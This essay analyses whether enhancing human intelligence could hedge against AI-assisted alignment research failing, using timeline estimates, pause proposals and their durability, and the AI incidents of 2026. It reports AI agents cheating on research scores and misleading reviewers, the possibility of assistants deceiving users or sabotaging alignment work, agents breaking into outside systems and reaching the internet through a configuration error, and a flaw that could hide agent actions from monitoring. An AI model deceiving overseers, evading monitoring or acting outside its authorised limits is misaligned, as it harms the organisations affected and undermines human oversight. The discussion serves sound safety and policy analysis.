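AI assistance could also fail because the assistants deliberately deceive the people they work for. We could infer little from such deception about when superintelligence will arrive, since an AI could sabotage alignment research whether progress was fast or slow. Current evidence of such behaviour is limited. Of the 1,601 methods that the agents proposed in Chen and colleagues' study, 39 involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Eight involved more worrying attempts to mislead a reviewer, but none shows an AI pursuing a secret long-term plan. If developers discovered that their assistants were deceiving them, companies and governments might respond in ways that changed how much time is left, but if the deception went unnoticed, they could carry on as before.

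Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI assistance to fail mainly because they think an AI able to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust. That reason does not depend on when such an AI is built, either. The table compares these failures with those caused by speed.

| Kind of failure | Time left, compared with other futures | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff is too short, or developers rush | Less, if early arrival and fast takeoff go together | Moderate for the next decade, weak for later arrivals |
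| AI lacks originality, and superintelligence needs it too | More | Weak: agents did badly on two open-ended questions, but superintelligence may not require that skill |
| AI lacks originality, but trial and error is enough for superintelligence | Less | Moderate that AI speeds up measurable work first, weak that this leads all the way to superintelligence |
| AI's alignment research contains errors that nobody notices | Less, because developers see no reason to stop | Strong arguments, but few direct tests |
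| AI assistants deceive their users | About the same, unless somebody finds out | Weak: some cheating for higher scores, no sign of long-term plans |
| Any AI able to solve alignment is too dangerous to use | About the same | Argument only |

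## Would restraint have to last for decades, and could it?

Most of the ways AI assistance could fail would not give researchers more time, and some would give them less. If companies are on course to build superintelligence in the next decade or two, enhanced children can help only if somebody holds back AI development until they are ready to do research.

The delay needed depends on when superintelligence would otherwise arrive. The short, middle and long estimates for enhancement end in 2058, 2076 and 2107. Restraint would therefore have to delay superintelligence by 28, 46 or 77 years if it were otherwise due in 2030, as in *AI 2040*, and by 13, 31 or 62 years if it were due in 2045.

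### The delays that people propose

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, hoped for an "extra year or two" in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

Plan A, the main recommendation of the AI Futures Project in *AI 2040*, would add ten years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, locate nearly all existing ones, and move them into data centres that both sides can inspect. They would then raise a shared limit on AI ability, pausing in the mid-2030s at AIs about as able as the best human experts. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group thinks people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it. The 2040 date is flexible, though. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), describing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, write that the pause could continue indefinitely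 if alignment were still unsolved.

*AI 2040* also sketches Plan S, a full shutdown of AI development. In the AI Futures Project discussion, one of the scenario's authors called it a serious proposal that might be better than Plan A. An employee of Lightcone, the organisation behind the LessWrong forum, would prefer either a version of Plan S that aims for more than 25 years or a variant of Plan A in which governments tightly restrict the supply of chips but let algorithms keep improving. The employee thinks this variant would often provide 15 to 30 more years on its own.

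MIRI's researchers want a halt to last until the main alignment problems are solved, "potentially decades". In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that a coalition led by the United States and China ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many. Inspectors would monitor runs above a hundredth of the limit, and nobody could keep more than about half a million dollars' worth of top chips outside a monitored site. The coalition would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, but people could keep using existing AI systems.

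The table assumes that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030.

| Proposal | Delay | Long enough for the short estimate (2058)? | Middle (2076)? | Long (2107)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 1 to 2 years | No | No | No |
| Plan A | 10 years, with the option of extending it | No, unless extended by 18 years | No, unless extended by 36 | No, unless extended by 67 |
| Limits on computing power | 15 to 30 years | Only near the top of the range | No | No |
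| Plan S | Open-ended; the Lightcone employee hopes for more than 25 years | If it lasts 28 years | If it lasts 46 | If it lasts 77 |
| Draft agreement by Scher and colleagues | "Potentially decades" | If it lasts 28 years | If it lasts 46 | If it lasts 77 |

A later starting point helps somewhat. If superintelligence were due in 2045, limits on computing power would delay it until between 2060 and 2075, which is late enough for the short estimate but slightly too early for the middle one. Plan A's ten years would still be too short for either.

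### When the restraint begins

These figures treat a slowdown as a fixed number of extra years, but the delay also depends on how close AI already is when the slowdown starts. Suppose AI companies still need r years of work at normal speed, and restraint makes progress k times slower. Superintelligence then arrives after

k × r years.

If governments slow companies down tenfold, superintelligence that was one year away would arrive in ten years, and superintelligence that was five years away would arrive in 50. A tenfold slowdown starting in 2030 would delay superintelligence until the middle estimate of 2076 only if companies were still at least 4.6 years away from it when the slowdown began.

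Anyone counting on enhancement should want restraint early. Scher and colleagues want to halt AI before it can automate AI research. Plan A would let AI get much closer to that point so that very able AIs can help with alignment. That may be worth the risk if AIs can help, but it leaves little margin if the agreement has to hold for another generation.

### What could end a long agreement

Governments might stop wanting restraint. Astral Codex Ten compares an AI deal with the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which held for a few decades before collapsing over tensions around Ukraine, and with the Iran nuclear deal, which barely lasted two years. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, longer than enhancement would take on the middle estimate, but India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested nuclear weapons in that time. The world has survived those failures,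 whereas a single country that built a misaligned superintelligence could make everyone else's compliance worthless.

A deal could also weaken while officially still in force. One critic objects that the AI Futures Project plan covers in great detail how to watch chips and threaten to destroy them, but has almost nothing on how governments would decide what to allow. A reader in the discussion thread imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper on a training method that makes its AI slightly smarter. In this scenario, the American regulator has 200 staff and a pile of unrelated complaints, and by the time it talks to its Indian counterpart, several rivals have copied the method. Nobody wants a diplomatic fight over something so small. The reader doubts that regulators could slow the improvement of algorithms by more than a factor of two in this way, and would rather rely on controlling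 chips and factories, which are physical objects.

Secret projects are a slower danger. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculates that a country using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion. That delay is reassuring for a deal meant to end in 2040, but not for one that must last until 2076.

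A co-author of the scenario argued in the AI Futures Project discussion that hidden chips would also matter more under a shutdown. A secret project with 100,000 chips gains little when legal projects have vastly more. But if everyone else has stopped, the same project could improve its algorithms for a decade and be only a few years from automating AI research. A reader who favours a shutdown replied that spies would probably find such a project, and that most AI chips break after about five years of use. If that is right, a secret project lasting until 2076 would have to replace its chips about nine times, and a hidden chip factory is much harder to run than a hidden data centre.

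Better algorithms are the hardest of these threats to contain over several decades. They reduce the computing power needed to build a given AI, so a fixed legal limit gradually stops being safe. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, so they would ban some research as well as large training runs. As an invented example, suppose a dangerous AI needs 10²⁷ calculations today, a thousand times their limit. If better algorithms halve that requirement every year, it will fall to the limit in about ten years. If regulators can halve the speed of progress, as the reader thought possible, it will take 20 years. For it to take 50 years, they would have to slow progress to a fifth of its original speed.

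Tight limits on chips might help slow advances in algorithms, many of which seem to depend on large experiments. Another reader wanted much stronger measures, including criminal penalties for spreading advanced AI research, modeled on American restrictions on military radar and nuclear weapons. Kokotajlo was open to this if the political will appeared, but he worried that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks. Secrecy also would not stop governments. If American and Chinese officials both knew of a very efficient algorithm, each government could run it without the other finding out.

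### What happens after a collapse

If an agreement breaks down, there may still be time, depending on how much computing power is available when the race resumes.

Plan A does badly here because it would hold back software while letting the stock of chips grow. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* estimates that total computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. According to the same paper, if the deal broke down in 2033, an intelligence explosion would happen 25 times faster than without the deal. In 2040 it would be about 600 times faster, so one that would have taken a year could be over in less than a day. Enhanced children who still needed a few more years would not have that time.

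Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, told Rodriguez and Cox that if the deal broke down, governments should destroy the data centres built under it, returning the world roughly to where it was before the deal. The threat of losing the data centres would also discourage cheating. This could work, but governments would have to destroy a large part of their own economies, or each other's, during the worst crisis in their relations.

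Dismantling the chip industry would shorten the time an agreement had to last. The reader who favours a shutdown proposes destroying many existing AI chips, the advanced factories, the machines that print the chips and the equipment for making those machines, and then dispersing the engineers. If the agreement later failed, the reader thinks rebuilding everything and training leading AIs again would take 10 to 20 years. An agreement made in 2030 would then need to last only 8 to 18 years to leave enough time for enhancement under the short estimate, and 26 to 36 years under the middle one. The economic damage would be very large, though the reader thinks that just announcing Plan A might cause a stock market crash 30% to 50% as bad.

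### The odds of a long deal

According to Rodriguez and Cox, the scenario's writers give Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. China is one reason for the low figure. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi reports an objection that China might accept equality with the United States but would refuse a deal that preserved an American lead, and that the United States would insist on keeping its lead. He agrees that finding terms both could accept will be difficult, but notes that many successful deals looked impossible until governments had a strong enough reason to make them.

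In a comment under Zvi's post, a member of the AI 2040 team wrote that the scenario's deal would have roughly a 50% chance of dissolving or significantly degrading by 2040. The team also gives a secret project about a 10% chance of developing AI better than top human experts by then without anyone noticing.

These estimates stop at 2040, so anything later requires an assumption about how the risk of collapse changes. If a deal starts in 2030 and has an even chance of surviving ten years, a constant hazard rate would be about 6.7% a year. The chance of lasting t years is then

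0.5^(t/10).

But agreements may get sturdier with age, because institutions grow up around them and governments get used to them. One way to model this is to assume that a deal that has lasted t years always has an even chance of lasting another t + 10. The chance of lasting t years is then 10/(10 + t), which falls much more slowly. The table also shows the chances under a constant hazard rate if rebuilding a dismantled chip industry takes 15 years, assuming a deal to dismantle it is no more fragile than Plan A.

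| Assumption | Enough time until 2058 | Until 2076 | Until 2107 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk of collapse | 14% | 4% | under 1% |
| Risk falls as the deal ages | 26% | 18% | 11% |
| Constant risk, plus 15 years to rebuild | 41% | 12% | about 1% |

Improving algorithms could also make the risk rise over time, which would make the chances lower than any of these. The table is a little too pessimistic, though, because the team's figure of 50% includes deals that are badly weakened but still slow AI down.

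All these figures apply only if governments make a deal. Using the authors' 5% to 20% chance of that, the chance of a deal like Plan A that is still in force in 2058 is only about 1% to 5%. By comparison, a reasonable middle estimate of the chance of having 30 years without any restraint was around 20%. So for someone with middling timelines, most of the hope of having enough time comes from AI turning out to be harder than expected. Someone who is nearly sure that superintelligence would arrive by 2035 without restraint has to rely almost entirely on restraint.

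### What the time would be for

Yudkowsky, MIRI and Benson-Tilsen all want a pause to be used for enhancing people. If the risk of collapse is constant, Benson-Tilsen is right that cutting a year from the lead time is worth as much as another year of pause. Bringing the middle date forward from 2076 to 2066 would double the chance that a deal lasts long enough, from 4% to 8%, the same gain as keeping the deal going for ten more years. Speeding up the technique might also be far easier than prolonging the deal, since a small group of biologists can work on it without any agreement between governments.

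But the equivalence holds only if the gap between the two dates is small enough to close. If superintelligence is certain to arrive in 2040, having enhanced researchers ready in 2066 is no more useful than having them ready in 2076.

*AI 2040* leaves enhancement out of Plan S, and a reader in the AI Futures Project discussion asked why. Kokotajlo replied that he had written the shorter scenarios in less detail and had left Plan S without a definite ending. He was also reluctant to raise a subject that angers many people unless he thought it was important, and he thinks enhancement matters less than its supporters believe. A few decades could prepare the world for superintelligence in other ways, such as better public understanding, widely available lie detectors, and a rule that companies must prove their AI is safe before building it. Enhancement could also backfire. Enhanced people might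 race to build superintelligence and get there faster because they are smarter. Brain implants might make people slightly insane, and a million people might use them anyway.

Kman, the enhancement researcher, found it strange to compare lie detectors with enhancement, which seemed obviously more powerful. Better public understanding might matter as much, but kman doubted that it could improve enough without widespread enhancement. Kman saw no reason why most enhanced people would want to race, and expected the majority to stop those who did. As kman understood it, the authors preferred Plan A partly because they could not see what anyone would do differently with the longer pause, and kman's answer was enhancement. Kman argued that humanity should not decide about superintelligence at its current level of ability, just as people should not make an important and irreversible decision while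 drunk or tired.

Kokotajlo was unconvinced, pointing out that many of the people racing at Anthropic and OpenAI are very intelligent. This shows that high intelligence doesn't guarantee caution, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because AI companies select for intelligence and plenty of intelligent people oppose what the companies are doing. His worry is more serious for the hedge than for kman's vision of a whole population with higher intelligence. If only a few thousand people are enhanced, there may be no enhanced majority to restrain those who join AI companies.

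Kman's argument gives Plan S a purpose but would not make it last longer. According to Zvi, the authors rejected a shutdown because they thought the agreement would be unstable unless AI kept advancing and people kept getting some of the benefits. Astral Codex Ten adds that a long delay would leave the world exposed to other dangers that AI might help with, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and concludes that the right length is decades rather than centuries. The upper end of that range would be long enough for enhancement. The reader who wants to dismantle the chip industry is more hopeful about the long run, because France and Germany were bitter rivals a century ago and are now friendly. If today's great powers were on similar terms by 2126, the reader would feel much better about restarting AI, and genetic enhancement in the meantime would help.

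### More time for AI assistance too

Restraint long enough to raise more intelligent researchers would also give AI-assisted alignment more time, which may prevent the failure that enhancement is supposed to insure against. Whether it does depends mostly on whether AI keeps working on alignment during the delay.

Under Plan A, governments would hold AI at the level of top human experts once it got there, and billions of AIs would work on alignment inside secure data centres while other AIs monitored them. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade to solve the problem, but that a billion trustworthy AIs thinking 100 times faster than people could plausibly do it in a few years. He still puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%.

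A slowdown of this kind directly addresses failures caused by a short takeoff. It would help enhancement much less. Plan A's AIs might perfect the biology very quickly, but even if the technique were ready in 2035, the remaining stages would take until 2057 using the short figures and 2070 using the middle ones.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that without restraint AI assistance fails in 60 futures out of 100, and that 6 of those leave enough time for enhancement. If Plan A cuts the failures to 30 and one in ten still leaves enough time, the hedge can help in only 3 futures. Plan A would make the world much safer while halving the chance that the hedge helps. To bring the number back to 6, governments would have to extend the pause in enough cases that the children were ready in one failure out of five. They would do so only if they knew that AI assistance had failed. If the AIs produced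 a flawed solution that looked sound, governments would presumably end the pause.

A shutdown works differently because it limits how capable the AI helpers can become. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, people could keep using current AI, which can already improve training methods for known faults but did badly on open-ended research. Several decades of help from these systems would surely be useful, and human researchers would also have time to develop the field. But if solving alignment requires much more capable AI, the helpers could not solve it during the shutdown. In the same example, suppose a shutdown reduces the failures only from 60 to 50 but leaves enough time for the hedge in three out of ten of those 50. The hedge could then help in 15 futures instead of 6.

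Of these proposals, dismantling the chip industry would most favor enhancement over AI assistance, because the AI helpers would gradually disappear as the remaining chips wore out.

Ordinary researchers might solve alignment during a shutdown, which would reduce the need for enhanced ones. Yudkowsky doubts that even 30 to 50 years would be enough for them, but if he is wrong, a long halt would be worth having even if nobody were enhanced. If enhanced researchers were still needed, they could also make AI assistance more useful when development resumed, because they might be able to check work that today's researchers cannot follow.

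## Would a visible failure of AI assistance bring restraint?

*AI 2040* gives a deal like Plan A a 5% to 20% chance, but that is an average over all futures, including those in which AI helpers succeed in aligning AI. A deal would presumably be more likely if governments knew the helpers had failed.

This depends on somebody noticing. Let v be the share of failures that people notice in time, a the chance of restraint after a failure they notice, and b the chance after one they miss. Given that AI assistance has failed, the chance of restraint is

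v × a + (1 − v) × b.

If the chance of restraint were 40% after a failure that people notice and 10% after one they miss (both figures are invented), the overall chance would be 34% if people notice four failures in five, but only 16% if they notice one in five. The true chance after a missed failure may be even lower than 10%, since a flawed solution that looks sound would reassure governments.

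### What people would have to notice

A visible failure would bring restraint only if people saw it early, while companies were still years away from superintelligence and a slowdown could gain a useful amount of time. People would need to understand the failure well enough to agree on what went wrong. They would also have to blame the technology rather than a careless company or a badly configured test, or they would only ask for better companies and tests. Finally, the failure would have to leave them able to respond, but one large enough to convince everybody might come from an AI that nobody can stop, and people can easily dismiss a small one as a bug.

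Failed alignment research is especially easy to overlook. It has no victims and no particular date, and a team with nothing convincing after two years looks much like a team that needs another six months. Its managers might decide that their AI helpers were not capable enough and build better ones, which would bring superintelligence closer. A failure would be more obvious if developers caught their helpers sabotaging the research, or if a safety method the helpers had approved failed on the next model.

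AI agents repeatedly acted outside their limits in 2026. Nothing that year was quite like the failure in question, but the reactions to these incidents are the best evidence available of what companies and governments do when AI visibly misbehaves.

### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In mid-July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI immediately stopped its most capable models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then let the work resume piece by piece. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for customers, and held back its largest planned training run of this kind. Smaller training runs and work on products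 continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The largest run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

That summer, Anthropic's models breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

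OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems and repaired the weaknesses they found. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

The public got a less clear account at the time. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked the pause to what OpenAI's agents had done on American government websites over the summer. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reported that OpenAI had disclosed those incidents only hours before news of the pause. If news outlets and the company can give different causes for a pause within days, people may find it much harder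 to agree on why a research programme failed.

In late September OpenAI also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). By early December the company was selling other new models, including Sol 6.2 (The Standard, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, 2026). It is unclear whether any of them replaces the shelved one.

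More problems came to light after training resumed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has now told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its main safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not checked the repairs. These findings do not seem to have led to a third pause.

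On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using any frontier-advancing model to help improve the abilities of later ones. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei wants a law making every leading company wait 60 to 90 days, and that he presents Anthropic's own measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

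### What governments did

Governments mostly talked rather than acted. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord does not require anyone to slow down.

A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The agenda includes sharing good ways to test advanced models and setting up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. That channel could help meet one of the requirements, because a government that hears about a failure quickly has more time to act on it.

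When Trump and Xi Jinping met in November, they agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. On the same trip, Trump said AI needs watching but that he opposes any global regulation that would "control or stifle" it.

### How far the pauses fall short

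| Measure | Delay | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first pause | 2 weeks, longer for its largest run | OpenAI is satisfied with its new safeguards |
| OpenAI's second pause | 11 days | OpenAI repairs the weaknesses it found |
| Anthropic's delay to its next model | At least 6 weeks | Anthropic is satisfied with its security and alignment |
| Anthropic's waiting period | 14 days per model, for some uses | It expires |
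| Waiting period that Amodei wants in law | 60 to 90 days per model, for some uses | It expires, unless an agency extends it |
| White House accord | None | |
| US–China dialogue | None so far | |

If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, waiting for enhancement would require a delay of 28 years, even on the short estimate. Six weeks is about 1/240 of that delay.

Short pauses could add up, and OpenAI expects to need more of them. Its two pauses covered 25 of the roughly 80 days between the Hugging Face attack and 1 October. If a company stopped all its AI development for the same share of every year, its progress would take about 1.45 times as long, so superintelligence that was four years away would arrive in just under six. A legally required wait of 90 days per model would have a similar effect if companies now produced a new model every six months and could do nothing useful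 while they waited. For enhanced children to grow up in time to help, the slowdown would have to be many times greater.

The evidence that failure caused the pauses is good, but the companies also gave other reasons. OpenAI acted at once after the July attack, and again in September. It attributed its first pause partly to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. Amodei's September essay gives AI's very fast progress since the summer as his first reason for slowing down. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted Anthropic's six-week delay. Anthropic also held back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June, months before either company disclosed its summer incidents.

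Companies would presumably adopt this kind of restraint whether or not AI assistance had failed, because they would be responding to AI becoming very capable. The restraint might give the hedge more time in general, but it would not add extra time in the futures where AI assistance fails, which is when people need the hedge most.

Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much any company has slowed down. A sceptical blogger points out in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* that only Anthropic knows when it had originally planned to start training, and that its products kept appearing on schedule. The blogger still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because the company told investors so in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Rivals have the same difficulty. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow similar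 standards, and says that its September pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). A company that has twice lost ground to rivals by pausing may be slower to pause again.

### Earlier moratoria

Scientists have held back a technology before. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Nobody had been hurt, but the group worried that new bacteria might spread disease. The pause lasted about seven months, until scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules in February 1975. It held because the field was small and researchers depended heavily on public money and trusted the scientists who had asked for the pause.

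AI companies have far more money at stake and many more rivals than the DNA researchers had. But the pause on DNA research resembles those of 2026 in one way, since it ended once researchers agreed on how to contain the danger. They could contain bacteria by using secure laboratories and strains that were unlikely to survive outside them, but nobody knows how to contain a superintelligence.

Restraint on human cloning has lasted much longer. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, many countries banned the cloning of people, and nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a baby. That is 29 years of restraint, slightly more than the short estimate for enhancement would require. But governments would give up much more by holding back AI than they did by banning cloning, which offers almost no profit or military advantage. Cloning is also dangerous for the child,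 and most people find the idea repellent.

In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. So a visible failure can bring restraint quickly, but this one restrained a technology that the strongest forms of enhancement may need. A public frightened by AI might become more cautious about other powerful technologies too, which would lengthen the hedge's lead time.

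Nuclear testing is the closest of these cases to AI, because it involved rival powers and a visible accident. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force. Its fallout sickened people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and a campaign against testing grew in many countries. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958, more than four years after the accident. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, and the United States followed within weeks.

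A 1963 treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but the superpowers went on testing underground for almost three more decades. The United States stopped only in 1992, 38 years after the accident, and by the end of 2025 it had gone 33 years without a test.

This later halt is the best precedent for restraint on the scale that enhancement needs. It lasted partly because earthquake sensors can detect most tests, and partly because the United States had already conducted more than 1,000 and could maintain its weapons with computers and laboratory experiments. The nuclear powers kept their bombs when they stopped testing, and AI companies could likewise keep their existing models during a halt. But the companies expect to gain far more from the next model than a nuclear power could from another test. A secret training run is also harder to detect than a nuclear explosion.

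### Could a short pause become a long one?

The events of 2026 support a link between visible misbehaviour and short pauses, but they are very weak evidence that failure would bring decades of restraint. The incidents looked like security problems, and the companies could find and repair the weaknesses within weeks.

A failure of AI assistance might have a longer effect because nobody would know how to repair it. Under Amodei's proposed law, for example, regulators could block the training of models above certain levels of ability unless safety had improved to match, according to Diario TI. If AI helpers could not deliver that improvement, companies would have to stay below the limit until somebody else did.

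On the same day, OpenAI made a related proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the limits could rise "as human capabilities grow". Taken literally, this would give AI companies a reason to want more intelligent people, although Altman may have meant people with better tools.

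Neither proposal is law, and Amodei has not suggested where the limits should be. The regulator would also need to recognise inadequate alignment research, so it could easily miss a failure that the developers had missed.

Amodei calls a full halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads this as an objection to America pausing without China, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. The hedge would need roughly that kind of pause. If the head of a company that favours slowing down would still oppose it, a visible failure would have to change many minds to bring it about.

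Some politicians already want a pause. VOA quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, who wants Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon, which might help. But a 28-year pause would span seven presidential terms, and any later president could undo what an earlier one had agreed.

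Suppose people notice half of all failures, and noticing one raises the chance of a deal from 10% to 40%. The chance of a deal after a failure is then 25%, compared with 10% if failure made no difference. But if the deal is as fragile as Plan A, the chance of a deal that lasts until 2058 is still only about 4% to 7%. That would rise to about 13% if the shock also gave the deal an even chance of lasting 30 years instead of ten. The extra durability would matter more than the extra willingness to make a deal, but nothing companies or governments did in 2026 gives much reason to expect that durability.

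## How much value does the hedge lose?

In 2022, four years before the *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen worked out what it is worth to start a slow plan sooner. In *The benefit of intervening sooner* he considers any plan that would prevent AGI from destroying the world once somebody completed it. Suppose the plan takes t years and people can start it either s₁ or s₂ years from now. The earlier start saves the world only if AGI would have arrived between the two finishing dates, t + s₁ and t + s₂. Averaging over how long the plan might take gives

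benefit = ∫ f(t) × [F(t + s₂) − F(t + s₁)] dt,

where f(t) is the probability density of the plan taking t years and F(y) is the chance that AGI has brought ruin by year y.

He then applies this to enhancement. He assumes that the enhanced people have no chance of solving alignment for the first 20 years after the technique exists. They must then complete ten successive stages of inquiry, each lasting two years on average. The whole process takes 40 years on average, a little longer than the 35 years that the middle estimates allow from IVF to usable results. For AGI, he uses a constant hazard rate of 5% a year. Having the technique in 5 years instead of 10 then lowers the chance of ruin by 2.3 percentage points. Having it in 5 years instead of 15 lowers the chance by 4.2 points, and having it in 10 instead of 15 lowers it by 1.8 points. If the hazard rate is 3%, the last figure rises to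 3.1 points.

These results are easy to check, because with a constant hazard the integral splits into two factors:

benefit = (0.95^s₁ − 0.95^s₂) × (average of 0.95^t).

The average chance that AGI arrives late enough for a plan whose technique exists today is 0.135. For 5 years compared with 10, the other factor is 0.774 − 0.599 = 0.175, and the product of the two is just under 0.024.

The *FAQ* has a simpler version, in which enhanced people save the world in exactly 40 years or exactly 50. At a 5% hazard the difference is

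0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.129 − 0.077 ≈ 5%,

and at 10% it is

0.9⁴⁰ − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.015 − 0.005 ≈ 1%.

Benson-Tilsen thinks that reducing existential risk by even one percentage point is very valuable. A reader with shorter timelines than his agreed and thought this part of the argument should be enough even for people who are fairly confident that AGI is close.

### Where the value comes from

At a 5% yearly hazard, AGI arrives within 40 years in 87 futures out of 100. The 5% gain comes entirely from the five or so futures in which it arrives between 40 and 50 years from now. This fits Benson-Tilsen's rule of thumb that finishing n years sooner is worth about n times the yearly chance of ruin around the date when the plan would finish. In his main example, that chance is a little under half a percent.

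That half a percent comes from assuming a constant hazard, which means that if AGI hasn't arrived before the 45th year, it is as likely to arrive in that year as it was in the first. Nobody has much evidence about whether the hazard is constant. For a forecaster who is sure that AGI will arrive within 30 years, finishing in 40 years instead of 50 is worth nothing.

The tail can also be fatter than under a constant hazard. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 60% chance that AI is progressing fast, with a 20% yearly chance of superintelligence, and a 40% chance that it is progressing slowly, with a 3% yearly chance. (These numbers are invented.) The median wait is then about six years, slightly shorter than with a 10% hazard. But the chance that superintelligence arrives between 40 and 50 years from now is 3.1%, about three times as high as with a 10% hazard, because it could still take decades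 if progress is slow.

To simplify, Benson-Tilsen explicitly assumes that the date of ruin is independent of the workings of the plan, and that ruin is certain without the plan. He also gives the enhanced researchers about a 93% chance of finishing within 50 years of the technique's arrival, which he admits is arguably optimistic. He advises readers to scale his results down for the chance that these researchers never solve alignment and the chance that ruin would not have happened even without the plan.

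A funder who gives AI assistance a fair chance of working has to make that last correction. If AI assistance fails in 54% of futures, for example, the benefit of having the technique five years sooner drops from 2.4 points to 1.3. But multiplying everything by 54% is right only if AI assistance is as likely to fail when superintelligence comes late as when it comes early. People who say the insurance fails when it is needed reject that assumption.

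### What the correlation does

To allow for a correlation, write the value of the hedge as

value = P(success) × P(AI assistance fails and T > L),

where T is time left and L is lead time. P(success) is the chance that enhanced people, given enough time, avert the danger. They might do it by solving alignment or, as Benson-Tilsen suggests in the *FAQ*, by working out how to keep a stronger ban on AGI in force.

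If failure had nothing to do with timing, the second factor would be P(failure) × P(T > L). The correlation therefore multiplies the value of the hedge by

P(failure, given that T > L) / P(failure).

The hedge loses value if this ratio is below 1 and gains value if it is above 1.

We can use the example of fast and slow progress to estimate how large the effect might be. Suppose AI assistance fails in 70% of fast worlds and 30% of slow ones, and that enhancement takes 30 years, slightly less than the short estimate.

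| | Fast worlds | Slow worlds | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Yearly chance of superintelligence | 20% | 3% | |
| Chance that AI assistance fails | 70% | 30% | 54% |
| Chance that 30 years are left | 0.1% | 40% | 16% |
| Chance of both, counting all futures | 0.05% | 4.8% | 4.9% |

If failure were independent of timing, the chance of both failure and enough time would be 54% × 16.1%, or 8.7%. It is 4.9%, so the multiplier is 0.56 and the correlation reduces the hedge's value by 44%. In a slow world, where each further year of waiting removes 3% of the remaining chance, adding 19 years to the lead time would cause the same loss.

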